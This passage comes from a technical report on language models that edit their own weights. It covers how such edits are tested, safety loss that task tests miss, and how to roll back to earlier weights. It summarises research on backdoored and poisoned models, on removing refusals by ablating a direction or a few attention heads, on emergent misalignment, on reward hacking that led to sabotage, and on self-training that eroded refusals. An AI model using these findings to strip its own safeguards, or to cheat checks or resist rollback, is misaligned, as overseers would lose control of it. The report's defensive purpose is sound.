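of the error measured on n examples, where δ is now a small chance of failure and c is a constant. The condition is also necessary. If capacity can grow without limit, then for any number of examples the learner can reach a family that fits all possible labels. A perfect fit then says nothing about new cases.

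For the acceptance rule, let R be a model's true error and R̂ its error on the validation problems. The system accepts an edit only if

R̂(new) ≤ R̂(old) − (2ε + τ), and capacity ≤ K

The old model's true error may be as much as ε below its measured error, and the new model's as much as ε above. Requiring an edit to lower the measured error by at least 2ε + τ allows for both gaps, so every accepted edit lowers the true error by at least τ. With ε = 0.02 and τ = 0.01, an edit would have to lower the measured error by at least 5 percentage points.

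The margin also limits the number of accepted edits, because the true error can't fall below zero. A model that starts with an error of 26% can accept at most 26 edits if each must lower the error by at least one percentage point. SELFWRITE has neither a margin for noise nor a minimum improvement, so it has no such limit.

The rule allows a system to reuse its validation problems because the bound covers every function in the family at once, so it still holds if the editor found an edit by studying earlier results. Wang and colleagues require users to fix the family and all the thresholds before looking at the validation problems. Anyone who changes the family or thresholds afterwards needs fresh problems or a reusable holdout.

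This protection requires too much validation data to be practical for a large language model. By the earlier estimate, ε is in the thousands for 27 billion weights and 500 problems, so the rule would reject every edit, however good. Lowering ε to half a percentage point would take about a million billion validation problems.

The capacity cap also has little effect in the November experiments. Wang and colleagues suggest using the number of weights as a practical proxy for capacity. An edit that keeps every matrix the same shape doesn't change that number, so it always passes. The cap would matter for a system that adds layers, because someone would at least have to decide in advance how large the network may become.

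Other assumptions also fit deployed models poorly. The training and validation examples must be drawn independently from one fixed source, but users bring new kinds of tasks. Changes must affect one part of the system at a time, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that real agents will change several parts together. The guarantee on the final model's error assumes that the learner picks the function that best fits its training data. Edits that a model writes for itself fall far short of this, though the guarantee for each accepted edit doesn't depend on that assumption.

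Modern networks routinely do well on new cases despite having far more weights than this theory seems to allow. Wang and colleagues answer that one oversized model may generalise well, but a system that grows through hundreds of edits accumulates risk. In one of their numerical experiments, a system that kept enlarging itself ended with a test loss of 0.409, against 0.350 for one that followed their rule. But the second system also had to show an improvement on validation problems before each change, so the experiment doesn't show how much the cap contributed. The theorem shows only that unlimited growth removes a worst-case guarantee, and a network can work well without one, as large language models do.

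*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies the same condition to safety training and argues that corrective feedback may stop generalising if a system's capacity can keep growing.

The margin is the more useful part of the rule for current models. A system can estimate the noise from paired differences, which gives standard errors of around a point instead of a bound in the thousands. This estimate covers only the edits tested, so the system has to correct for how many it tested and keep the test results from leaking to the editor.

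### Limits on rank and size

Before testing an edit, SELFWRITE also checks it against the limits described earlier, a rank of 64 and 10% of each matrix's norm, or size. These limits are easy to check but still allow drastic changes.

In the earlier example of a matrix that writes equally strongly along 5,000 directions, deleting one direction changed the matrix by 1.4%. An editor could delete 50 of them and still satisfy both limits. It could also use the whole allowed change on one direction, writing along it seven times as strongly as the matrix normally writes along any direction. Real matrices have directions of unequal strength, but the same principle applies.

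Each matrix has its own allowance, and an editor can change many matrices at once. The allowance resets after each merge. Over five generations, the total change to a matrix could reach 1.1⁵ − 1, or 61% of its original norm, with a rank of up to 320. Limiting each matrix's distance from its original weights would prevent this drift.

Even edits far below the limit can matter. The first edit submitted by Fan and colleagues' model measurably improved accuracy, though it changed the two output matrices in layer 8 by only 0.6% and 0.1% of their norms. Long answers can magnify the effects of such small changes. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of falling into a loop at each token. It would get through 10,000 tokens without looping 37% of the time. An edit that halved the chance per token would raise this figure to 61%, while one that doubled the chance would lower it to 14%.

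The rules can also exclude good edits. Fan and colleagues got their largest gain by shifting the time-step bias. SELFWRITE's editors couldn't have made that change, because they can edit only the network's linear matrices and the bias is a separate list of constants.

A more informative test could run the model on ordinary text before and after an edit and reject the edit if the next-token probabilities change too much. This test would have caught the arithmetic circuit described earlier, which left a small model unable to handle ordinary language. It would miss changes that appear only on unusual inputs.

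### Inspecting an edit without running it

A person or another model could look for such hidden changes in the weights. Goworek and colleagues tested this on poisoned models, which are trained to misbehave when their input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. GPT-6 Astra read the weights as plain text and couldn't run code.

| What Astra had to pick out | Successes |
|---|---|
| A small language model poisoned during its original training | 10 of 10 |
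| A small language model poisoned by extra training afterwards | 7 of 10 |
| A malicious adapter | 23 of 32 |

Coin flips would score at least 7 out of 10 about one time in six, so that result is weak evidence of skill. They would score at least 23 out of 32 only about one time in a hundred. The adapters are the closest match to a self-edit, since SELFWRITE also stores its edits as low-rank adapters.

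Astra never found a trigger or described the malicious behaviour. An operator who received such a warning would know that something might be wrong but not what to test for. The warning would be enough to reject an edit if false alarms are rare, but it would help little in repairing a model already in use.

Astra's audits may have been shallow because the edits in the self-editing experiments lie deep inside a language model, where the weights have no obvious connection to the input. When Astra studied networks that play simple games, it relied mostly on the input layer, where the weights show which parts of the board matter. For three new games that Goworek and colleagues had designed, it recovered the layout of the board but mostly missed how the games worked.

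Inspection works much better on networks that a model has written as explicit programs. GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't write a strong Breakout network itself, but it translated Astra's network into Python that made the same move in every game state tested. A weaker model may be able to check a stronger one's work if that work consists of a few deliberate rules. Most self-edits so far don't consist of such rules, because their numbers come from averages over a model's internal activity.

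A reviewer can read the program that builds an edit to see which layers it changes, which answers it compares, and whether the editor combined earlier candidates based on the gate problems they fixed. The code can't show which other behaviours depend on the direction that the edit weakens.

The model that wrote an edit may be a poor reviewer of it. Qwen3.8-27B, the starting model in SELFWRITE, passed the easiest of Goworek and colleagues' auditing tasks, but it named the game that a small network played in only 50 of 132 attempts, compared with 17 of 116 when the weights were shuffled. A stronger model would do better, though Astra still missed nine of the 32 malicious adapters. Inspection can therefore justify rejecting an edit, but an edit that passes inspection still has to be tested.

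## Loss of safety behaviour that task tests miss

A mathematics test contains no requests that a model should refuse. A model can therefore pass the test after an edit that makes it more likely to lie or help with a crime, or less likely to follow its operator's instructions. Safety behaviour (refusal, honesty and following instructions) uses the same layers and residual stream as mathematics, so an edit aimed at one can affect the other.

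### What the self-editing experiments left untested

Neither of the November preprints tested the safety behaviour of a self-edited model. Fan and colleagues measured accuracy in mathematics and how many answers ran out of tokens. Two of their image benchmarks, HallusionBench and POPE, check whether a model reports things that a picture doesn't show, but they used these only for the repair of the damaged copy. The repaired copy scored 69% on HallusionBench and 81% on POPE, while the undamaged model scored 89% on both. Zhang and Li merged four edits based only on mathematics results.

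The two edits with the largest gains could plausibly have side effects. Session 8's edit makes the running summaries in all 48 Gated DeltaNet layers fade up to 1.65 times as fast. At a point in the text where half of some information would have remained, as little as 32% remains after the edit. An operator's instructions usually come at the beginning, sometimes thousands of tokens earlier. The model may still follow them as well as before, because its 16 ordinary attention layers can still access them, but short mathematics problems can't show whether it does.

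The edit in session 2 replaced each of the last layer's two output matrices, W, with W − 5uuᵀW, where u is the direction that separates finished from unfinished answers. This reverses the matrices' output along u and makes it four times as strong. Whether that affects safety depends on what else the network uses u for.

### Refusals can depend on very little

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion weights. Each model relied heavily on one direction in its residual stream to refuse harmful requests. Removing that direction made the models comply with most such requests but hardly changed their scores in general knowledge and school mathematics. A system that accepted edits on those scores alone would not have detected the loss of refusals.

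An edit meant to improve mathematics could do some of this damage by accident. Let r be the refusal direction and u the direction that the edit targets, both of length 1. If a matrix writes an output along r, the projection edit removes the fraction

α(u·r)²

of it. Two random directions among 5,000 have a dot product of about 0.014, so the loss is negligible even at α = 5. If the dot product is 0.3, the loss is 0.45% at α = 0.05, the strength of the first edit that Fan and colleagues' model submitted, and 45% at α = 5, the strength of session 2's edit. Session 2's direction wasn't random, but nobody measured its overlap with refusal.

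Researchers have also traced refusals to individual attention heads. For each harmful request, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) disabled the one head that contributed most to refusing it, which holds about 0.006% of the weights. The share of requests that got a harmful answer rose from 4% to 64% in Llama-2-7b-chat and from 27% to 55% in Vicuna-7b. Disabling one fixed head for all requests raised the share to as much as 72%. Shrinking the head's output instead of disabling it, which is closer to ordinary pruning, had a smaller effect. Their paper, *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, also reports that such heads matter little for helpfulness, so a test of helpfulness would probably miss the loss.

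Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, found that safety behaviour in four chat models also depended on a small number of heads. Llama-3, for instance, gave detailed answers to harmful requests after losing 50 of its 1,024 heads. Many of the same heads ranked highly for all 50 requests in the test. However, these heads were mostly in the middle and later layers, whereas Zhou and colleagues had found theirs mainly in early layers. Both methods point to a few heads, but not the same ones, which makes it hard to list the heads to protect.

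In the same experiments, as Huang and colleagues removed more heads from Qwen, it replied more often that it wasn't sure what the user meant. With 200 heads removed, 46% of its replies took this form. A safety test whose judge checks only for harmful content would pass these replies, so a badly damaged model can look safer than a working one.

Low-rank edits can do similar harm. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024), Wei, Huang and colleagues identified the parts of Llama-2 chat models that mattered for safety but not for general usefulness, which made up about 3% of the individual weights or about 2.5% of the ranks. Removing them largely ended refusals but left most other abilities intact.

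All of these studies searched for the most damaging change, which an editor working on mathematics does not do. They show how much damage a small edit can do, but give little evidence of how often that happens by chance. Untargeted pruning can be harmless or even useful. *Pruning for Protection* (Hasan, Rugina and Wang, 2024) found that moderate pruning by a standard method could make chat models more resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, without hurting accuracy on ordinary benchmarks.

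### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Evidence on accidental damage comes mostly from fine-tuning. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, trained chat models on Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions and answers with no harmful intent. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, used narrower tasks. Both studies tested the models with the same kinds of harmful request before and after training.

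| Training data | Model | Harmful answers before (%) | Harmful answers after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (everyday instructions) | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.5 | 31.8 |
| Alpaca (everyday instructions) | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.3 | 16.1 |
| SAMSum (summaries of chats) | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 1.5 | 23.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 1.5 | 3.3 |

The last row is the most relevant to self-editing, because both November preprints worked on mathematics. Training on school mathematics raised Llama's accuracy there by about 16 points and barely affected its refusals. This is some reassurance, but the model is old, small and trained by gradient descent. Its refusals fell far more when it learned to summarise chats, a task that looks no more dangerous than arithmetic, so a task's name is a poor guide to the risk.

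### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can damage much more than a model's refusals. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes insecure code without telling the user. They then asked it eight questions unrelated to programming. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, including claims that AI should rule over humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers.

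The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, so the insecure code alone did not cause it. The model seems to have learned from the original examples that it was the kind of assistant that deceives people. In another version, Betley and colleagues trained the model to write insecure code only when a trigger phrase appeared. Its other bad behaviour then also appeared only with the phrase, so a safety test that didn't include the phrase would have missed it.

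*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) later produced the effect with a single rank-1 LoRA, so SELFWRITE's rank limit of 64 does not protect against it.

A self-edit built from right and wrong mathematics answers contains no examples of deception, so it seems less likely to cause emergent misalignment. The risk is greater for systems that train on automatically scored programming tasks, because a model can learn to cheat the scoring. Anthropic's study *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that learned to cheat on programming tests during reinforcement learning and then also attempted sabotage. Ordinary safety training made the model behave well in chat tests, but it still misbehaved when it acted as an agent.

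### Self-training over many rounds

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025), the broadest study of self-improving systems, compared models before and after several kinds of self-training. These included Absolute Zero, in which a model invents programming tasks and learns by solving them, and AgentGen, in which it invents environments and planning tasks. All the models trained with these two methods became less safe on the study's benchmarks, which covered harmful requests, risky code and the conduct of agents.

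Shao and colleagues also repeated Absolute Zero's training on two Qwen models with 7 billion weights and measured safety every ten steps. The share of safe answers fell gradually over 200 steps, so the change at any single step may not have looked alarming. Absolute Zero starts from base and coding models, which have had less safety training than a finished assistant and so have less safety behaviour to lose. But AgentGen started from a finished Llama assistant with 70 billion weights, and its safety declined too.

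A third system, SEAgent, learns to operate a computer by practising the steps it recently got wrong. After self-training, it carried out harmful instructions that it had previously refused and clicked on phishing websites that it had avoided.

These are before-and-after comparisons, so they don't show that self-generated tasks are worse than other training data. Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions also weakens refusals, and the cause in both cases may be many updates that never rewarded a refusal. The source of the training data matters little to an operator, because a self-training system makes such updates unattended.

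Safety behaviour can also weaken without any change to the weights. In a study by Shao and colleagues, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B repaired software for three rounds and wrote down the strategies that worked. With these notes in its context, the agent refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4%. The share of successful attacks rose less, from 0.6% to 20.6%, because many of the attempts it no longer refused still failed. Deleting the notes would undo both changes. SELFWRITE also gives its editors a growing record of earlier attempts, so a safety test of the editor should include that record to match the conditions under which it writes edits.

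Zhang and Li give the risk of drift under repeated self-training as their reason for judging every edit on fixed problems that the editor can't read. They cite *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026), on the collapse of code models under recursive self-training. A fixed mathematics test guards against a collapse in mathematics, but in every generation it would miss a slow loss of refusals like the one in Absolute Zero.

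### Safety tests as a condition of acceptance

The most direct countermeasure is to reject any edit that lowers a safety score by more than a set amount. Yao's acceptance rule already includes a retention test on reasoning problems, and adding harmful requests to that test would be enough to do this.

Such a test would take little compute. In each generation, SELFWRITE samples up to 16,000 answers to compare eight candidates on the gate set. Giving 300 harmful requests to both the winner and the original model would add 600 answers, and most refusals are short. If the winner gave no harmful answers to its 300 requests, an operator could be 95% confident that its true rate of harmful answers to similar requests is below about 1%. With 100 requests, the limit would be about 3%.

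Safety tests should compare each edited model with the original model, not only with the model that wrote the edit. If each merge is allowed to lower the safety score by one point, five merges could lower it by five points and all pass.

The choice of requests matters more than their number. A well-trained model refuses nearly all plain harmful requests, and a slightly weakened one may still do so. Strong jailbreaks succeed too often to show further weakening. Three of the four attacks that Huang and colleagues used already got harmful answers from Llama-3 every time, so no edit could have made its score worse. Requests that the unedited model refuses only sometimes would reveal a small change in either direction.

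A useful test set also needs harmless requests that sound suspicious, to catch a model that refuses every request or answers it vaguely. It needs tasks that use tools, since the Anthropic study found misbehaviour in such tasks that chat tests missed. For the time-step edit, it should include long conversations that start with a rule. These tests would not detect misbehaviour that appears only in response to a hidden trigger.

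### Protecting directions, weights and first words

Other countermeasures are meant to prevent the damage rather than detect it. Researchers designed and tested all of them on ordinary training or on edits from fixed procedures, and none of the studies applied them to edits that a model wrote for itself.

If r is a known refusal direction, an editor can subtract from u the part that lies along r and use what remains,

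u′ = u − (u·r)r

rescaled to length 1. Because r·u′ = 0, the edit W − αu′u′ᵀW leaves everything that the matrix writes along r exactly as it was. Later layers still receive a different stream, though, and may write something else along r themselves.

Yao's edit for looping models already protects normal reasoning in a similar way. The protected states come from practice answers in mathematics, so they do not include states in which a model refuses a request. Adding these would be a small change, but the constraint would still protect only the average refusal exactly, and unusual refusals less well.

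Freezing the important weights seems to work less well. Wei and colleagues froze the weights they had identified as critical for safety, but fine-tuning on harmful examples still broke the model's safeguards. Training could presumably bypass the frozen weights by changing their inputs. A save function like the one in Fan and colleagues' system could easily block edits to certain heads, but on this evidence, doing so would offer limited protection.

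Constrained fine-tuning limits changes in the model's output instead of its weights. Qi, Panda and colleagues observed that safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer, where a refusal begins, so they added a penalty for changing the model's probabilities for those words. After training on chat summaries, the rate of harmful answers was 3.2% with the penalty and 23.4% without it, and the summaries were almost as good. After training on school mathematics, the rate was 2.0% with the penalty and 3.3% without it, but accuracy was about four points lower with the penalty.

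An editor that doesn't use gradients can't train with such a penalty, but the system could still take the same measurement. Before sampling any answers, it could run one forward pass per harmful request to measure how far an edit has moved the probabilities of the first word.

### Spreading refusals over more heads

Developers could also make a model's safety behaviour more robust before anyone edits the model. Huang and colleagues did this by randomly switching off attention heads during extra safety training. For harmful requests, they switched off each head with probability one half and doubled the output of the others to keep the total about the same, but they left all heads on for harmless requests. The model trained on its own earlier answers to both kinds of request, so it had to learn to give the same refusals with whichever heads remained.

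| Model | Harmful answers under four attacks, before (%) | After (%) | MMLU before (%) | MMLU after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 38–100 | 0–0.7 | 46.4 | 45.6 |
| Llama-3 | 74–100 | 0–1.3 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| Qwen | 81–100 | 0–2 | 54.2 | 53.2 |
| Qwen-2 | 75–100 | 0.7–21 | 69.9 | 70.0 |

Refusals of harmless but suspicious-sounding requests changed by at most 2.4 points, so the models did not become safer by refusing everything. Harmful answers also increased much more slowly when Huang and colleagues removed heads from the new models. The table compares each model with its original version, so some of the improvement may come from the additional safety training rather than from switching off heads.

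This should help against edits that prune or scale individual heads, but it may help less against a projection edit. Many heads can write along the same refusal direction, and an edit that weakens this direction in a layer's whole output matrix affects all of that layer's heads at once. The successful self-edits so far have changed whole matrices or layers, so the obvious next experiment is to repeat one of them on a model trained this way.

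### Edits that strengthen safety, and human confirmation

Weight edits can improve safety behaviour as well as weaken it. In *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues (2026) computed edits without training, using forward passes on a small set of paired prompts. The edits make a model less likely to obey instructions to lie or to produce sexist text, and a user can't remove them by changing the prompt. On two tests of instructed lying with five models, the share of honest answers was 6.2 and 4.6 points higher than with the best rival method. The advantage was statistically significant for three of the models.

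Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues chose the behaviour and the prompts themselves. A self-editing model can use much the same operations, and could in principle repair its own refusals after an edit meant to improve its mathematics, but it would first need a test that showed the loss.

Fan and colleagues end their preprint by calling for a safety evaluation of each self-modified model alongside the task test, and for a person's approval before anyone uses it. Approval would have taken little effort in the experiments so far, which produced only a handful of accepted edits. However, a person who has only the mathematics scores and a list of several thousand numbers has no more information about refusals than the automatic rule had.

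## Restoring earlier weights, and what that does not undo

Some harmful edits will pass every test, so operators need a way back to an earlier model. How they can restore it depends on what they saved before the edit.

### Four ways back

| Method | What the operator must have kept | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reload a snapshot | A full copy of the earlier weights | Exactly the earlier weights |
| Detach an adapter | The base weights, with the edit never merged into them | Exactly the base weights |
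| Subtract a merged edit | The numbers in the edit | Close to the earlier weights, but not always equal |
| Retrain | Training data and a test that shows the fault | A different model that may behave like the old one |

Snapshots are large but practical to store. The models in the self-editing experiments use bf16, a number format that takes two bytes per weight, so a snapshot of 27 billion weights takes about 54 GB. Forty such snapshots would fit on a single large hard disk.

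A low-rank edit takes much less space to store than the matrix it changes. A rank-64 edit to a 5,120 by 5,120 matrix holds 655,360 numbers, 2.5% as many as the full matrix. At that ratio, edits to every matrix in the model would take little more than a gigabyte.

Detaching an adapter is the quickest method, but the server has to compute an unmerged adapter's output for every token, in addition to that of the base weights. For the matrix above, this adds about 2.5% to the arithmetic. Five generations of unmerged edits would add about 12.5%, which is one reason to merge them.

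Retraining is the last resort, and it can hide a fault instead of removing it, as safety training did in Anthropic's study of reward hacking.

### Why subtracting an edit can fail

Subtracting an edit from the weights doesn't always restore their earlier values, because computers round every weight to a value that its number format can store. In bf16, neighbouring values are 0.0078125 apart just above 1 and 0.00390625 apart just below it. If a weight is 1.0 and an edit adds 0.003, the sum is closer to 1.0 than to 1.0078125, so it rounds to 1.0 and the weight doesn't change. If an operator later subtracts 0.003 to undo the edit, the result is 0.997, which rounds to 0.99609375 instead of the original 1.0.

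Subtracting an edit restores most weights correctly if the edit is small compared with them. A weight of 1.5 stays at 1.5 when the operator adds 0.003 and then subtracts it. Errors arise when the edited value falls in a range where bf16 values are spaced more widely than they are around the original weight. For example, adding 0.1 to a weight of about 0.001 gives 0.101, which bf16 stores as roughly 0.10107. Subtracting 0.1 then leaves 0.00107, about 7% more than the original weight.

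Zhang and Li add each edit at 32-bit precision and then round the merged weights to bf16, so subtracting an edit later may not recover the earlier weights exactly. The rounding errors would probably have little effect on the model's answers, but nobody would have tested the resulting weights, and the operator couldn't confirm the restoration by comparing files.

The kind of edit also matters. After a projection edit, W′ = W − αuuᵀW, an operator who knows only u and α can in principle recover the original matrix:

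W = W′ + (α/(1 − α)) uuᵀW′

The correction factor α/(1 − α) is about 0.053 for α = 0.05 but 99 for α = 0.99, so at the higher value the correction also magnifies any rounding errors along u. At α = 1 the formula fails because W′ has no component along u. The operator then needs the row uᵀW from the original matrix. Zhang and Li's stored edits include this row. Clipping also destroys information, so undoing it requires a copy of the old values.

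RadixArk's *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes a way to record weight changes without rounding. Miles is a reinforcement learning system that repeatedly sends new weights from the machines that train a model to the servers that run it. To send less data, it can compare the old and new files bit by bit and record a 1 wherever they differ, an operation called XOR. If the old bits are 0110 and the new ones are 0101, the record is 0011. XORing 0011 with 0101 gives 0110 again, so the same record can install an update and exactly remove it.

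An XOR record works only on the version it was made for, and applying it a second time reverses the change. Miles therefore stores the name of the base version with each record. For self-edits, the main disadvantage would be size, because a low-rank edit can change nearly every number in a matrix, and its XOR record could then be almost as large as the matrix.

### Keeping new behaviour in a removable part

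Konduru (2026), in *On the Structural Limitations of Weight-Based Neural Adaptation*, turns the detachable adapter into a design rule called reversible behavioral learning. The base weights θ stay frozen, and everything the model learns later goes into separate weights φ. An unload operation deletes φ and leaves θ. To measure how fully a model returns to its old behaviour, Konduru defines a recoverability factor:

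RF = 1 − D(original, restored) / D(original, adapted)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two models' output probabilities differ. If D is 0.5 after an adaptation and 0.05 after restoration, RF is 0.9.

In tests with Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 and 3 billion weights, unloading φ brought the divergence below 0.000001, which gives an RF of 1. Konduru also altered the models' weights directly. The mildest alteration left a divergence of 0.17 in the smaller model and 0.36 in the larger one, and the strongest left about 15 in both. Konduru concludes that direct changes to shared weights are structurally irreversible.

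The comparison is lopsided because the directly altered models had, by design, no snapshot to return to, while the other group's frozen base weights serve as one. With a snapshot, both groups would have scored 1. Konduru states this condition openly, so the argument is sound, but it shows only that operators must keep the original weights if they want to restore them.

The reported numbers also conflict. One table gives an RF of 0 for direct changes, while another gives 30%, 40% and 10% for models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights. Those percentages rise and then fall, so they only weakly support Konduru's claim that recovery gets worse as models grow.

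A more useful proposal is to measure the remaining divergence separately for each prompt, because an average over many prompts can hide a large change on one. Operators could run this check after any restoration, including one from a snapshot. Konduru acknowledges that an adapter can be unsafe while it is attached, even if it can be removed later.

### Updates that disappear when rounded

Merging usually destroys the boundary between the old weights and the edit. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Cell Learning*, found a way to preserve it in 4-bit models. Such a model saves memory by storing each weight as a code for one of 16 levels, multiplied by a scale that a block of weights shares. Every number close enough to a level rounds to that level, and Liu and colleagues call this interval the level's cell. They train the update so that each weight moves only within its cell:

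w = ŵ + m · tanh(t)

The released value is ŵ, and m is the distance from it to the nearer edge of the cell, less a small safety margin. The number t comes from two thin trained matrices. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, training can't push a weight out of its cell. For example, if the levels are 0, 0.1 and 0.2, the cell around 0.1 runs from 0.05 to 0.15, and an update might move a weight from 0.1 to 0.13, which still rounds to 0.1.

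An operator can therefore restore the released model either by deleting the update, which is a separate file of 0.1 to 0.4 GB for models of around 30 billion weights, or by rounding the updated weights using the original scales. Rounding works even after the update has been merged into the weights, whereas subtracting a merged update in bf16 leaves rounding errors.

In Liu and colleagues' paper, people choose the texts and start every update, and gradient descent computes it, although the title refers to language models that update their own weights. The formula doesn't require gradient descent, so a model that writes its own edits could put them through the same tanh limit.

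On published 4-bit versions of Qwen3 and Gemma models, the method's updates taught the models 83–99% of a collection of real facts. Rounding returned the original code for every weight that the method covers. In the largest test, it covered about 24 billion of the model's 27 billion weights.

But even here, 37,443 of a model's 8 billion weights left their cells after one update when the software stored them in fp16, another 16-bit format. With 32-bit storage, none did. Some cells were narrower than fp16 could resolve, so Liu and colleagues froze the 272,192 weights in the affected blocks. In two long series of updates on a smaller model, one weight out of 1.4 billion still ended up outside its cell.

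The guarantee covers only the released file, not the updated model's behaviour. After six updates, the 8-billion-weight model's score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a plausible continuation, had fallen from 67.7% to 54.0%, and its scores on three other benchmarks had fallen by 3.0 to 4.7 points. An update could also introduce false facts or harmful behaviour and still round to the original codes.

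The space inside the cells also gets used up if each update starts where the last one ended. In a 1.7-billion-weight model, each update leaves roughly 80% of the remaining space, so about a third is left after five. Operators can make new space by rounding the updated weights to a new 4-bit file, but this changed between 1.1% and 34.6% of the codes. After that, rounding restores the new file, and only an ordinary snapshot can restore the old one. Liu and colleagues ran most of their experiments once, including the series of updates, so these rates may differ in other models.

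### When later edits depend on the bad one

Zhang and Li's system SELFWRITE merged four edits in a row. If an operator later found a fault in the second, subtracting that edit alone could do new damage, even if the arithmetic were exact.

For example, suppose a matrix writes 10 units along some direction. The second edit adds 10, and the third, which the editor computed with the second in place, subtracts all 20. If the operator then withdraws only the second edit, the matrix writes −10 units, so the third edit reverses the output along this direction instead of bringing it to zero as intended.

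It is safer to return to the version before the bad edit and drop every later edit. The operator could then rerun the later editing programs on the restored weights. In the example, the third program would measure 10 units and remove 10. Each resulting edit would need a new test because it would differ from the one that passed.

Rerunning the programs is safe only if they are trustworthy. In SELFWRITE, a model that already contained the second edit wrote the third and fourth. If the fault could have influenced what that model wrote, the operator should discard its programs too and let the restored model start new sessions. This problem doesn't arise in Fan and colleagues' experiment because its edits never build on one another.

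Liu and colleagues tested another way to keep edits independent. They gave each of several writers a fixed share of every cell, so that the updates could be added together and any one could be removed. With two writers on different subjects, the combined model recalled 86.6% of their facts. With four, it recalled 50.7% overall and only 2.6% for the writer that lost the most. The updates stayed in their cells but still interfered with one another's effects on the model. Removing one could therefore change how the others behave, and an operator would have to test for this.

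Software can rebuild any earlier version from the original weights and the accepted edits, so an operator doesn't need to keep a full snapshot of each one. The software must merge the edits in their original order and round at the same points as before, or some weights may differ. For SELFWRITE, this would mean storing one 54 GB file and four small ones instead of five large ones. Comparing the rebuilt file's hash, a short fingerprint of its contents, with one recorded at the original merge would confirm that the version is exact.

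### What a snapshot needs besides weights

Restoring the weights alone is enough only if nothing else has changed. To continue training from a snapshot, developers also need the optimiser's state. In Miles, this state takes 12 bytes per weight, for a 32-bit copy of the weights and Adam's two running averages. For 27 billion weights, that is 324 GB, six times the size of the bf16 weights. When Miles keeps this state on disk to save memory, it will not resume from a checkpoint that lacks it, because training would restart with empty averages. Edits made without gradients have no optimiser state to save.

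Restoring an agent's earlier weights can remove a fault from the weights but leave it in the agent's memory. For example, notes in the memory of Shao and colleagues' coding agent weakened its refusals. Operators should either restore such notes from the same date as the weights or delete them. In a system like SELFWRITE, they should do the same with the record of earlier attempts.

The snapshot also needs the tokenizer, which turns text into numbers. If a newer tokenizer gives some words different numbers, the restored model will read the wrong words. The snapshot also needs the matching chat template, which marks who wrote each message, and the matching parsers, which extract tool calls from the model's output. RadixArk checks these combinations on a live model, because a template can pass a test on its own and still fail with a real parser.

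Serving code, sampling settings and low-precision scales also affect the model's answers. Liu and colleagues point out that a hash of a 4-bit model's codes wouldn't detect a change in its scales. Doubling every scale would double every weight without changing any of the codes. The recorded hashes should therefore cover every file the running model uses.

Operators can occasionally restore a snapshot on a spare machine to find any missing pieces before an emergency. If they saved the model's output probabilities for a fixed set of prompts when they made the snapshot, they can compare the restored model's probabilities with the saved ones for each prompt.

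### Restoring every server

A large service runs copies of a model on many servers, and a rollback is complete only when all of them hold the restored weights. Sending a few test questions is not a reliable way to check this. If one server in 100 still runs the withdrawn model and requests go to servers at random, there is about a 60% chance that 50 test questions will all miss it.

Miles shows how software can check every server directly. Before it evaluates a model on a separate group of servers, it loads the snapshot onto each one and confirms that each reports the expected version. It also records which version produced each answer, so it can detect a score that mixes two versions. Miles isn't a rollback system for public services, but a similar problem arises each time training produces new weights.

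A matching version number doesn't prove that a server has the right weights, so Miles also checks the weights themselves. When a server installs an update from an XOR record, Miles computes a checksum for every tensor of the resulting weights. If any checksum is wrong, Miles stops the update before any server loads those weights. For debugging, Miles can also fill a server's memory with random numbers before the first transfer, then compare every weight with the trainer's copy. Any tensor the transfer missed will still contain random numbers and fail the comparison. Without the random numbers, a missed tensor might go undetected because the server already held the right values, by chance or from an earlier load.

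An operator who restores earlier weights must also decide what to do with answers still being generated. Miles can abort them, let them continue on the new weights, or return them to the queue and resume them later. For routine training updates, resuming saves work. After a safety fault, the operator should probably abort them, because a resumed answer would begin with text from the withdrawn model. Earlier replies in a long conversation also contain that model's text, and only starting a new conversation removes them completely.

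Copying the weights can be quick. In RadixArk's tests, direct transfers moved Kimi K2, a model with a trillion weights, from 32 training machines to 32 serving machines in about seven seconds. A public service would take longer because it has to keep answering users during the change.

### Keeping control of the restoration

Checksums like those in Miles catch damaged files, but they offer little protection against a program that can replace both a file and its recorded checksum. A digital signature is harder to forge because the operator signs the snapshot's hash with a secret key, and each server checks the signature with the matching public key. A program without the secret key could still damage the snapshot, but it couldn't get the servers to accept a different file as the original.

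A valid signature shows who approved a file, not whether the model is safe. A withdrawn model may still have a valid signature from its release, so servers also need a signed list of the versions they may run. Otherwise someone could reinstall the faulty model and still pass the servers' checks.

The signing key and the snapshots should stay on systems that the editor can't reach. Storage that allows new files to be added but doesn't allow old ones to be changed or deleted protects against both accidents and sabotage, and the 2026 agent incidents made sabotage harder to dismiss. A person or a simple independent program should be able to start a rollback without the edited model's help or approval, and the monitoring that triggers it shouldn't depend on that model alone.

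### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

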